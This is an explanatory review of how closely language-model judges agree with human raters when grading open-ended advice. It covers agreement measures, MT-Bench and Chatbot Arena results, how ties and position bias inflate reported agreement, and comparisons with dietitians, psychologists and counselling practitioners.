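# How far language-model judges agree with human raters on the quality of open-ended advice

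## How language-model judges work and how their agreement with people is measured

A language-model judge is a language model instructed to score an answer, usually written by another model, or to choose the better of two. The prompt supplies criteria or a rubric (written standards, usually with a scale), which the judge applies to the text (*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, 2026). Developers turned to judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because older automatic methods, which compare an answer with a reference answer, work badly on questions that have none. The practice spread after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, reported that a strong judge agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. In medicine, the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026)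 counted 7 studies using judges in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026. Eighteen of those 134 studies dealt with mental and behavioural health, where the graded text is often closer to advice than to diagnosis.

Advice, meaning an answer to a personal, practical or ethical question, is harder to grade than an arithmetic problem. For example, a 52-year-old woman might ask a chatbot whether she should resign from the county council where she has worked for nineteen years and move in with her father. He lives alone three hours away and has fallen twice since the spring.

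Suppose she could get either of two answers. The first is polished. It opens with sympathy for how painful the choice must be, covers finances, career, family communication and self-care under bold headings, and ends with the reassurance that there is no wrong decision. Nothing in it is false, but it is so general that it would also suit a man of 30 whose mother is losing her memory, with no changes.

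The other answer is a single plain paragraph. It advises her not to resign yet, but to ask the council for three months' leave or shorter hours and use the time to have a doctor find out why her father keeps falling. The cause may be treatable, and how much care he needs depends on it. The answer also advises her to check how leaving now would affect her pension and to ask her father whether he wants her to live with him, which her message doesn't mention. The example assumes that the plain answer shows better judgment.

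### The two judging formats

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives the woman's question and both answers, labelled A and B. In the standard prompt, Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to be impartial, to ignore the order and length of the answers, and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge returns a short explanation, then the letter A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. Because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first, researchers often run each pair twice with the order reversed. Zheng and colleagues adopted the stricter rule that an answer wins only if it wins in both orders, and a split result counts as a tie.

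In single-answer scoring, the judge receives the question and one answer, and returns an explanation and a score from 1 to 10. Researchers can still get a pairwise verdict by scoring both answers and comparing the scores.

The formats have different weaknesses. Comparing every pair among 6 chatbots takes 15 comparisons per question, and among 30 chatbots it takes 435. Single scores avoid that growth, but two answers of slightly different merit may both get an 8, and scores may shift when the researcher changes the judge model. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise verdicts suit collecting preferences, and single scores suit work that needs an absolute mark, such as grading against a rubric.

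The criteria have changed little. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a prompt template for each format, with helpfulness, accuracy and clarity as the criteria for a single answer, and helpfulness, accuracy and depth of explanation for a pair. Healthcare rubrics often add safety or empathy. But a judge using the general prompts isn't told to consider what the council worker is trying to achieve, what her father wants, or what would probably happen if she followed the advice. The judge might count these things under "helpfulness" or leave them out, and so might a human rater given the same prompt.

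### Five measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which judge and rater give the same verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, note that the established test sets for judges still use it as their main figure. The rate depends partly on how researchers treat ties. If a tie is allowed as a third verdict, two raters who pick at random agree a third of the time, rather than half. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support replies, therefore reports one rate with ties and another for only the pairs on which both judge and rater picked a winner. Dropping ties also removes many of the pairs that somebody found hard to separate, which may be the interesting ones in a study of advice.

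The agreement rate also leaves out luck. Suppose a judge and a lay rater each compare 100 pairs of answers, each prefers A in 80 of them, and they agree on 80. The counts must then be these:

| | Rater prefers A | Rater prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers A | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Judge prefers B | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Two raters with the same habits but no interest in the answers would both land on A in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both on B in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They would agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, rises above this chance agreement, *p*ₑ, as a share of the distance it could have risen:

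κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

If each of them had preferred A half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. A judge that chose A in every pair without reading the answers would also agree with this rater 80% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

The table also shows something that can't be seen from the 80% figure, which is that the judge agreed with the rater on only 10 of the 20 pairs where the rater preferred B. If A were the more polished answer in every pair, the judge would have agreed with the rater in only half the cases where the rater preferred the less polished answer.

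When nearly all verdicts fall into one category, chance agreement is so high that a few mismatches can lower kappa sharply even though the raters almost always agree. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that kappa values therefore can't be reliably compared across studies. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) addresses this by reporting the raw agreement rate alongside the corrected figures, and any such study is more informative with both. Plain kappa also ignores the size of a disagreement, so scores of 7 and 8 count as a mismatch just as much as scores of 1 and 10. Weighted versions give partial credit for near misses.

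For numerical scores, many researchers report a correlation, most often Pearson's, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line. It doesn't measure whether the scores themselves match. If a rater gives five answers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the judge gives them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though the judge scores every answer two points higher. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, treat correlation as only an entry test because a judge can pass it while being consistently too harsh or too lenient. The leniency in this example doesn't affect how the answers are ranked, but if a company showed users only advice that scores 7 or more, the judge would pass three answers and the rater only one.

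The intraclass correlation can catch that error. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2022) defines it as the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between raters or random error. The coefficient has two main forms, described in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016). The consistency form allows a constant gap between raters (*y* = *x* + *c*), while the absolute-agreement form requires their scores to be equal (*y* = *x*). For the five answers above, consistency is a perfect 1. The variance between answers is 2.5 and the variance between the two raters is 2, so absolute agreement is 2.5 / (2.5 + 2), or about 0.56. *Intraclass correlation*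 (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends computing both forms, because a consistency value above the agreement value indicates a systematic gap between raters.

An intraclass correlation can be low because the raters disagree or, as Koo and Li point out, because the items differ too little for any rater to tell them apart, and the value alone does not show which. Ten competent, similar answers to the council worker would probably produce a low value even among careful raters. The value is also generally higher for the mean of several raters than for one rater, so it is hard to interpret unless its form is stated.

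*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines Krippendorff's alpha as 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters and any kind of scale, and it allows missing ratings, which is useful because the members of a panel seldom all rate every item. In Krippendorff's example, two raters sort ten items into two categories and agree on six. Alpha is 0.095, hardly better than chance, because one category accounts for 14 of the 20 ratings. For the table above, alpha is 0.378, almost the same as kappa. Alpha does not show why raters disagree. Geijer and colleagues note that it does not distinguish a rater who always scores two points too high from one who scores erratically.

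All five measures compare ratings with other ratings, not with the merit of the advice. Statisticians call agreement among ratings reliability. Validity is whether a rating captures what it is supposed to capture, and researchers need an outside standard to establish it.

### Human–human agreement as the yardstick

A kappa of 0.5 may be enough for one purpose and useless for another, and the verbal labels for kappa values, such as "moderate" and "substantial", are conventions. Researchers therefore usually compare judge–human agreement with human–human agreement, the rate at which people agree with one another on the same items.

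If two people agree on only 65% of pairs, it makes little sense to expect a judge to agree with them on 90%. A judge that agrees with one person as often as a second person does could replace that second person at a fraction of the cost. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which is not about advice, makes the usual argument that the judge's agreement with the experts falls within the range of the experts' agreement with each other, and that this supports using the judge at scale. Han and colleagues use the same idea as a test. They group the judge with three human annotators, compute kappa for every pair, and check whether the judge's average stands out from the humans' kappas.

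Comparing a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other is fair only if the judge and the human are scored against the same reference. A judge scored against the average rating of five people has an easier target than a person scored against one other person, because averaging removes much of the variation between individual raters. Even when a judge and a held-out human rater are scored against the same reference, the comparison can show only that the judge is interchangeable with that kind of rater, who may have skimmed the answers.

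### Why advice has no answer key

For mathematics, Zheng and colleagues also describe giving the judge a reference solution along with the answer to grade. Nobody can write such a solution for the council worker, because whether a daughter should give up her career for her father is a contested question, one on which informed people disagree for reasons other than carelessness or missing facts. Her question also involves matters of fact that an answer can get wrong, such as the pension rules and the possible causes of the falls.

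Studies of language-model judges tend to collect several human ratings of each item and merge them, often by majority, into a single "gold label" that serves as the correct answer. If three of five raters prefer one answer, the label records a win for that answer and omits the other two raters' disagreement. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, object that raters differ for several reasons and that merging treats all these differences as noise. Some differences are noise, as when a rater loses concentration. But two raters may also read the criteria differently, one taking "helpful" to mean giving a clear recommendation and the other taking it to mean leaving the decision to the person seeking advice. And a rater who finds both answers reasonable has to pick one if the form allows only one choice. Guerdan and colleagues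 suggest letting raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable, which would record that they accept more than one.

So the phrase "agreement with people" is incomplete until a study names the people, and for advice there are several candidates.

- **Lay raters** are the cheapest and most common. They read a stranger's problem for a few minutes and bear none of the consequences.
- **Professionals**, such as counsellors, doctors or social workers, have seen how similar cases ended. They also bring the habits of their profession, and a financial planner and a social worker could easily rank the council worker's two answers differently.
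- **The advice-seeker** knows her own aims better than any outsider. Users of Chatbot Arena, the public voting site that Zheng and colleagues built, are in this position, since they vote on answers to questions they asked themselves. An advice-seeker may also reward sycophancy, that is, an answer that affirms what she already believes or has done because she will like it.
- **Later outcomes** are not ratings at all. A researcher could return after a year and find out how the woman, her father and her finances are doing. This comes closest to the purpose of advice, but it is slow, and luck intrudes: she may follow sound advice and fare badly, and nobody will ever observe the year she would have had on the other course.

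### Fluent advice and wise advice

These references can disagree because advice can have two kinds of merit, fluency and wisdom. Fluent advice is clear, polished, warm or thorough in presentation, regardless of the merit of what it recommends. Wise advice shows sound judgment about the person's aims, other people's interests, uncertainty and likely consequences. Psychologists define wisdom more elaborately, but this definition is enough for the example. The polished answer is fluent, while the plain one is arguably wise because it puts off the irreversible step, identifies the unknown fact the decision depends on, and takes into account that the father has a say.

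Advice can be both well written and wise. Somebody could add headings and a kind opening sentence to a wise but plain answer, for example. Clarity also has practical value, because people cannot act on advice they do not understand. In ordinary collections of answers, the better-written answer may often be the better-considered one, which makes agreement figures hard to interpret. A judge that responded only to fluency would still agree with raters who cared about wisdom, provided the two qualities usually occurred together in the answers they saw. It would agree with the raters even more closely if they were also responding mostly to fluency.

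## Votes on general chat: MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

The claim that language-model judges agree with people more than 80% of the time is based on votes that Zheng and colleagues collected in 2023 on ordinary chatbot answers. Their judges (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1) are now several generations old, so the figures don't show how well current models agree with people. They still matter because researchers keep citing them, including some who study subjects much closer to advice.

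### The 2023 votes

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, STEM knowledge, and humanities and social science. Every question has two turns. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then asks the chatbot to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 and three weaker open models (Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B) answered all 80 questions.

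Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, then compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. Zheng and colleagues call them experts because they were more skilled than average crowd workers, but they would be lay raters on a question of personal advice. They got nearly the same instructions as the judge, plus a request to use the tie button sparingly. They earned $20 for 20 questions, which the researchers put at about $35 an hour. That works out to less than two minutes to read the two turns and four answers for each question and vote.

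The second set of votes came from Chatbot Arena, where unpaid visitors put their own question to two anonymous chatbots and vote on the answers. The researchers drew a random sample of 3,000 single-turn votes from about 30,000. Each conversation was rated only by the person who had it, so the study has no human–human agreement rate for Arena.

The study reports the agreement rate both with ties counted (random choice would give 33%) and with ties left out (50%).

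| | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and labelers, MT-Bench first turn | 66% (1,343 votes) | 85% (859 votes) |
| Labelers with each other, MT-Bench first turn | 63% (721 votes) | 81% (479 votes) |
| GPT-4 and Arena users | 64% (3,066 votes) | 87% (1,944 votes) |
| GPT-3.5 and Arena users | 54% (3,061 votes) | 83% (1,567 votes) |
| Claude-v1 and Arena users | 53% (3,062 votes) | 84% (1,475 votes) |

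The results on second turns were similar, except that with ties counted, the labelers agreed with each other (67%) more often than with GPT-4 (66%). A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, because a judge that votes with the majority matches more raters than a typical rater does. Zheng and colleagues therefore also computed how often individual labelers matched the majority vote, which is the upper bound for any judge. On first turns, this rate was 81% with ties and 90% without. GPT-4 was within 5 points of the upper bound without ties, but 15 points below it with ties.

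### The votes that the headline figure leaves out

A tie arose when the labeler pressed the tie button, GPT-4 declared a tie, or GPT-4's verdicts in the two orders conflicted. The 85% figure covers only the votes in which both the labeler and GPT-4 named a winner. It omits 484 of the 1,343 first-turn votes, or 36%. The Arena figure of 87% omits 37% of the votes.

The table's two columns also show roughly what happened in the omitted votes. GPT-4 and the labelers agreed on about 886 votes, of which about 730 are in the tie-free set. In the remaining 156, about a third of the 484 omitted votes, both recorded a tie. In the other two thirds, only one side named a winner. On Arena, both sides recorded a tie in only about a quarter of the omitted votes.

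Leaving ties out makes weak judges look almost as good as strong ones. In a separate test, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked the judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. Claude-v1 reached the same verdict in both orders only 24% of the time, and in 75% of cases it favoured whichever answer came first. Yet its tie-free agreement with Arena users, a figure that omits 52% of the votes, was 84%, three points below GPT-4's, because so many of its order-dependent verdicts had been counted as ties and dropped. There is still a reasonable case for leaving ties out, since people differ in how readily they press the tie button, and a researcher who only wants to rank chatbots loses little by ignoring near-equal answers.

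Newer judges show the same pattern in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of search-result relevance. Every model tested looked reliable once ties were excluded. In about 75% of the tied pairs, the model gave contradictory verdicts in the two orders with confidence above 0.95 both times, so a confidence score would not have flagged these pairs as doubtful.

The omissions are probably uneven across subjects. Zheng and colleagues found that verdicts stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped in 86% of math and coding comparisons, but in only 44% for STEM knowledge, 42% for writing and 36% for humanities. If the main data followed the same pattern, the open-ended questions lost the most votes and contributed the least to the 85%. The council worker's question about her father resembles those questions more than coding ones.

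### Why agreement depends on the gap between the answers

Zheng and colleagues also computed agreement, excluding ties, for each pair of chatbots. It was about 70% for pairs with similar win rates and nearly 100% for pairs with the most unequal win rates.

Part of the explanation is that a large difference is easy to see. In one example, a user asks for three examples of how the US central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA-13B answers with "increasing the money supply" three times in slightly different words, while Vicuna-13B explains the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. Almost any reader would choose Vicuna, and so did GPT-4. The order of the answers also matters less when the difference is large. When the order was swapped, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, but in only 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1.

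High agreement on lopsided pairs is also partly a result of arithmetic. Suppose a judge and a labeler each choose the stronger chatbot 95% of the time, and their exceptions are independent. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of pairs, even though neither can tell when the weaker chatbot has given the better answer. For evenly matched chatbots, the same calculation gives 50%. So agreement close to 100% on lopsided pairs may show little more than a shared opinion about which chatbot is better. The 70% agreement on close pairs is more informative. If chance agreement there is about 50%, it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.4.

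The 85% average therefore depends on which chatbots the researchers included. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many pairs were unevenly matched. Six strong models would have produced a lower figure with the same judge and labelers.

Recent judges are still less consistent when two answers are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports a test on student essays that humans had scored. GPT-5.4-mini had a consistency of 0.84 when the scores differed by two points or more, 0.73 when they differed by one, and 0.62 when they were equal. The smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 0.53 to 0.19. A user choosing between two current chatbots for advice is likely to face close pairs, since neither is likely to make a mistake as obvious as repeating one phrase three times.

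### What the votes say about advice

None of the eight MT-Bench categories is personal or ethical advice. Arena users could ask about anything, and some presumably asked for advice, but the 2023 analysis does not separate their votes by subject. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the study focuses on helpfulness, largely neglects safety, and combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into one verdict. If a labeler preferred the polished answer given to the council worker for its tone, and GPT-4 preferred it for its coverage, the study would record agreement. It would record the same agreement if both preferred the plain answer because it put off an irreversible step.

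*MindTailor*, the study of emotional-support replies, nonetheless uses MT-Bench's human–human agreement rates of 63% and 81% as its reference point for acceptable agreement. Pairs of its judge models exceeded both figures, giving the same verdict on 66% to 76% of comparisons with ties counted and on 82% to 91% without. But human–human agreement depends on the items and the raters, so how often graduate students agreed about code and blog posts is weak evidence of how often two counsellors would agree on what to tell a grieving person.

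The MT-Bench study also measured how people reacted to the judge's explanations. When a labeler's vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, the voting page showed GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. The labeler could call it wrong, or call it reasonable and either keep or change the vote. Labelers found the verdict reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

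Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4's judgments may help people judge better, and their published example supports that reading. The task is to write four headlines about bio-energy that handle its ethical dilemmas carefully. One answer ignores the dilemmas in all four headlines, as GPT-4 noted in its explanation. A labeler working at two minutes per question could easily miss this, but could confirm it in seconds after reading the explanation. If most labelers who changed their minds did so for reasons like this, some of the recorded disagreements were human mistakes, and the 66% understates how good the judge was.

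Alternatively, the explanations may have persuaded people whether or not the verdicts were right. GPT-4 could produce a plausible case for either side. When it compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, it chose the first and called it more detailed and organized. When the order was reversed, it chose the other answer and called that one more detailed and wider in range. A labeler who disagreed with either verdict would have read a sensible-sounding argument against their own choice. GPT-4 also described both chatbots' answers to a logic puzzle as accurate, though both were wrong.

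Zheng and colleagues showed labelers only the verdict that GPT-4 had reached, so the 34% fits either reading. An experiment could separate the two readings by showing some labelers an argument for the verdict GPT-4 had rejected and counting how many changed their vote. The second reading is harder to rule out for advice. The council worker can look up a claim about her pension, but she can't quickly check a claim that one answer is "more empathetic" or "more balanced". The figures also imply that in about 41% of cases, labelers called the opposing verdict reasonable but kept their own. That suggests many pairs had two defensible verdicts, even on questions much less contested than hers.

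### Newer judges on similar votes

On MT-Bench, newer judges do somewhat better than GPT-4 did. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models on 400 of the original human votes, counting ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.549, when it applied a five-part rubric, reasoned step by step and judged each pair in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% agreement with the same method.

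Soumik also concludes that the judges' preference for one position has become negligible. This conclusion is weaker than it looks because the test pairs were identical answers, which the 2023 judges already rated as ties. Those judges failed when the answers were similar but not identical, and the essay results above suggest that close pairs still cause trouble.

The same study found a much larger difference between judges and people over formatting. It used 30 pairs in which one answer had markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) and the other expressed the same content in plain prose. Two human annotators preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of pairs, and only GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the humans. The sample is small, but a judge can evidently reach about 70% agreement on MT-Bench and still have a preference for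 headings that people mostly don't share, which would favour the polished answer to the council worker.

Agreement is much lower on recent Arena votes. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) compared judges with individual English-language votes on the 20 chatbots that appeared most often in a recent Arena dataset. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.08 to 0.17 and was highest for Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3.1 Flash. If raters choose each of two answers equally often, a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on just under 59% of pairs.

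This does not mean that judges have got worse since 2023, because the chatbots in the newer dataset are stronger and much closer in quality, and kappa values from different sets of items are hard to compare. People found the task hard too. When Lushtaku and colleagues re-rated 200 of the questions, in French and English, their kappa with the original voters was only 0.2. One likely reason is that an outsider had to guess what the original voter wanted from the answer. If so, the problem should be worse for personal advice, where the asker's aims matter more and the message often leaves them out.

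Judges that do poorly on single votes can still rank chatbots fairly well. Lushtaku and colleagues replaced the human votes in 2,000 comparisons with a judge's verdicts and recalculated each chatbot's Elo rating, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The average error was 54 points, roughly the lead that gives a chatbot a 58% chance of winning. Errors on individual questions partly cancel when averaged over many questions, so a developer comparing two models may be satisfied with a judge that is barely better than chance on any given pair. Averaging does not help a person who asks for advice and gets a single answer that the judge was wrong to choose.

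Agreement is also modest on other kinds of chat. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human votes (A, B or tie) on chatbot answers that contain advertising. The best judges without special training matched the human label 48% to 50% of the time. A majority vote of eight judges did no better, evidently because the judges shared many of the same errors.

Few studies break their results down by type of question, and those that do don't treat advice separately. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sorts 4,676 Arena comparisons into creative writing, coding, factual questions and persuasion. It finds that averaging three judges over five wordings of the prompt brings the verdict closer to the individual human vote. Lushtaku and colleagues break their results down by language instead, and they could not rule out that the judges were guessing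 in three languages.

The nearest thing to a test on everyday advice is a small part of *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The study ran 21 judges on about 50,000 pairs of answers from 17 public sources and found 66.5% average agreement with the reference labels, which came from people, other models or benchmark criteria. Seven people also rated 23 selected cases, including questions about a home workout routine, becoming a morning person and care after a tooth extraction. The majority of judges and the majority of people chose the same answer in 13 of the 22 cases that allowed a comparison. The researchers had picked 21 of the 23 cases because models disagreed about them, so the result doesn't show how often judges and people agree on everyday advice in general.

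Cao and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences over which qualities should count for more. They asked each judge which answer was better overall, and separately which was clearer, more specific, more insightful and so on, for 87 attributes. On the workout question, the 19 judges in that analysis split 8 to 11 over the better answer. But all 19 found answer B more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable verdict on insight found answer A more insightful. The human raters also agreed more often on attributes (92% of comparisons) than on overall choices (62%). The judges weighted the attributes very differently. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. When the researchers kept each judge's attribute verdicts and only refitted the weights to the reference labels, average agreement rose from 66.5% to 72.0%.

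For advice, refitting a judge can therefore raise its agreement rate by matching it to the priorities of whoever supplied the labels. If those people put warmth before consequences, the refitted judge will too.

### A judge that matched readers until the pairs were close

*JudgeArena* and MT-Bench differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show what happens to one judge when the answers become closer in quality. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) comes nearer, but it is about short stories, and whether its result carries over to advice is an open question.

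The researchers started from 97 stories that human readers had already scored for authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity. The stories varied widely in quality, and the readers agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.72. The researchers tried several models and prompts, and for each of the five criteria kept the combination that best matched the readers. The resulting judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.646 with the human scores. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same stories to select the judge and to measure it.

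They then gave the judge 60 new pairs of stories. In each pair, a reasoning model (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and a comparison model (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3) had each written a story from the same premise. Seven undergraduates read all 60 pairs and chose the better story in each. Their alpha, averaged over the five qualities and the overall choice, fell to 0.070, close to chance. Overall, they gave 55% of their votes to the reasoning models. They favoured GPT-5 over GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-V3 over DeepSeek-R1. The judge gave the reasoning model's story the higher average score in 59 of the 60 pairs, including 19 of the 20 DeepSeek pairs.

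The near-unanimity came from small differences in score. The judge scored each story separately from 1 to 5, and in the DeepSeek pairs the reasoning model's stories averaged only about 0.2 points higher. A slight but consistent preference is enough to decide almost every close pair, though it would hardly affect a correlation across stories of very different quality. All five versions of the judge had the same preference, so comparing them with each other would not have revealed the problem.

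The judge's scores were higher for stories with shorter sentences, most strongly for engagement (a correlation of −0.70). The readers' overall choices also went with shorter sentences (−0.59), so style may have influenced both, not just the judge. The comparison is also limited because there were only seven readers, they had to choose a winner even when they saw no difference, and their overall preference is not quite the same as an average of five scores. With readers this divided, it is unclear what a better judge should have done, except perhaps report that the pair was close.

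### Voters' standards change

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) show in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that the standard behind human votes partly changes over time, although all these comparisons treat it as fixed. They analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of chatbots whose versions stayed the same throughout. Arena voters can choose A, B, a tie or "both are bad".

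For the same pair of unchanged chatbots, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Across the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the questions and for changes to the website did not remove the increase. Individual voters' own share also rose over time, by 1.90 points a month, and voters who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

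Voters' choices between the two answers were steadier. Among votes that named a winner, the stronger chatbot's share fell somewhat in 2023, when votes were few, and showed no trend in 2024. The drift therefore probably does not make a judge that picks the better of two answers out of date. But the tie-free agreement rate leaves out the kind of vote that did drift. The standard pairwise prompt has no "both are bad" option, and Zheng and colleagues merged those votes with ties when they trained their own judge on Arena votes.

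The drift matters more for judges that give single scores, particularly if a company uses a cut-off score to decide which advice to show. A cut-off set to match what people accepted in 2023 would have let through answers that similar people rejected in 2024. Chen and colleagues could remove most of the drift for a given chatbot by subtracting the monthly change seen in pairs that did not involve it, but this method requires people to keep voting on a fixed set of models. They also could not tell whether voters had come to expect more or become better at noticing flaws. The later votes would be a better reference for a judge if voters had learned to spot bad advice, but no better than the earlier ones if voters had only grown used to better chatbots.

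## Panels of professionals rating advice

A lay reader may prefer an answer about diabetes or panic attacks without noticing that it contains a dangerous mistake. Several research groups have therefore compared language-model judges with dietitians, counsellors, psychologists and managers on questions much closer to personal advice than those in MT-Bench.

### Dietitians and psychologists

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues made one of the first such comparisons in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024). They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, which GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo each answered. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their own field. Ten lay raters per field did the same. The judge was GPT-4. Random choice would give 50% agreement.

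| | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Professionals and GPT-4, standard prompt | 64% | 60% |
| Professionals and GPT-4, told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay raters and GPT-4, standard prompt | 80% | 80% |
| Lay raters and GPT-4, told to act as an expert | 76% | 76% |

The paper's abstract gives only the 68% and 64% figures, which come from a judge prompted to act as a dietitian or psychologist. Under either prompt, the professionals agreed with each other more often than with the judge, and the lay raters agreed with the judge more often than the professionals did. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the model shared lay people's priorities because developers had tuned it mostly on lay preferences.

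The samples are small, though. All eight judge figures are multiples of 4%, which is what one verdict on each of 25 questions would produce. If the researchers compared the judge with each panel's majority on 25 questions, the instruction to act as an expert changed the result on only one question per field, and the gap between lay raters and dietitians was four questions. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference between lay raters and professionals, but a value that low would require treating the individual votes as independent. A majority is also easier to match than one colleague's choice, so the comparison with the professionals' 75% and 72% may overstate how well the judge did.

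The reasons people gave for their choices are more informative than the percentages. GPT-4 often treated the more detailed answer as the clearer one, while the professionals wanted plain language and no more detail than the reader could use. One psychologist preferred a short list of symptoms because a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) might worry needlessly over a long one. Another called an answer harmful because it told the reader what condition they probably had from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4's explanations mostly repeated details from the answers and did not flag such possible harms to the reader. However, the explanations are weak evidence of how GPT-4 chose, because the researchers asked for them only after it had given its verdict.

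Telling the judge to act as an expert didn't reliably increase its agreement with experts. Its agreement with the psychologists on which mental health answer was clearer fell from 70% to 40%, although only about ten questions asked about clarity. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the instruction made the judge favour technical vocabulary.

### One hundred practitioners and nine judges

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *CounselBench*. They took 100 questions from CounselChat, a public forum where therapists answer anonymous posts. The questions covered 20 topics, including grief, parenting, domestic violence and relationships at work. For each question, they kept the therapist's answer with the most upvotes and generated one answer each from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. No answer was longer than 250 words.

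One hundred mental health practitioners each rated all four answers to each of five questions, in random order and without knowing that models had written any of them. Every answer got five independent ratings, for a total of 2,000. The practitioners scored overall quality, empathy, specificity, factual consistency and toxicity (harmful, dismissive or stigmatising language). They also recorded whether the answer gave medical advice that only a licensed professional should give, and copied out the sentences they objected to. Half of them spent more than 82 minutes on their 20 answers.

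| Practitioners' average | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Therapists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1–5) | 3.28 | 4.29 | 3.26 | 2.60 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.37 | 4.22 | 2.76 | 2.72 |
| Specificity (1–5) | 3.46 | 4.63 | 3.50 | 3.29 |
| Factual consistency (1–4) | 3.53 | 3.70 | 3.52 | 2.92 |
| Toxicity (1–5, lower is better) | 1.78 | 1.36 | 1.64 | 2.56 |
| Gives medical advice | 7% | 14% | 8% | 17% |

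Krippendorff's alpha among the practitioners ranged from 0.72 for toxicity to 0.83 for empathy, and was 0.82 for overall quality. These values are high for open-ended advice, probably in part because the answers differed widely in quality, with Llama's averaging 4.29 and the therapists' 2.60.

Nine models then rated the same answers on the same scales: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, two Llama models, two Claude models and two Gemini models. None of them is current, and only GPT-5 came out after early 2025. Three had also written some of the answers. The prompt asked for all six ratings at once and forbade explanations, so most of the judges could not reason before scoring. A better prompt might have improved their results.

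Most of the judges scored the answers higher than the practitioners did. The difference was largest for factual consistency, where the judges often gave model-written answers perfect or nearly perfect scores. All nine judges gave toxicity scores at the bottom of the scale, even to answers that practitioners had found harmful or inappropriate.

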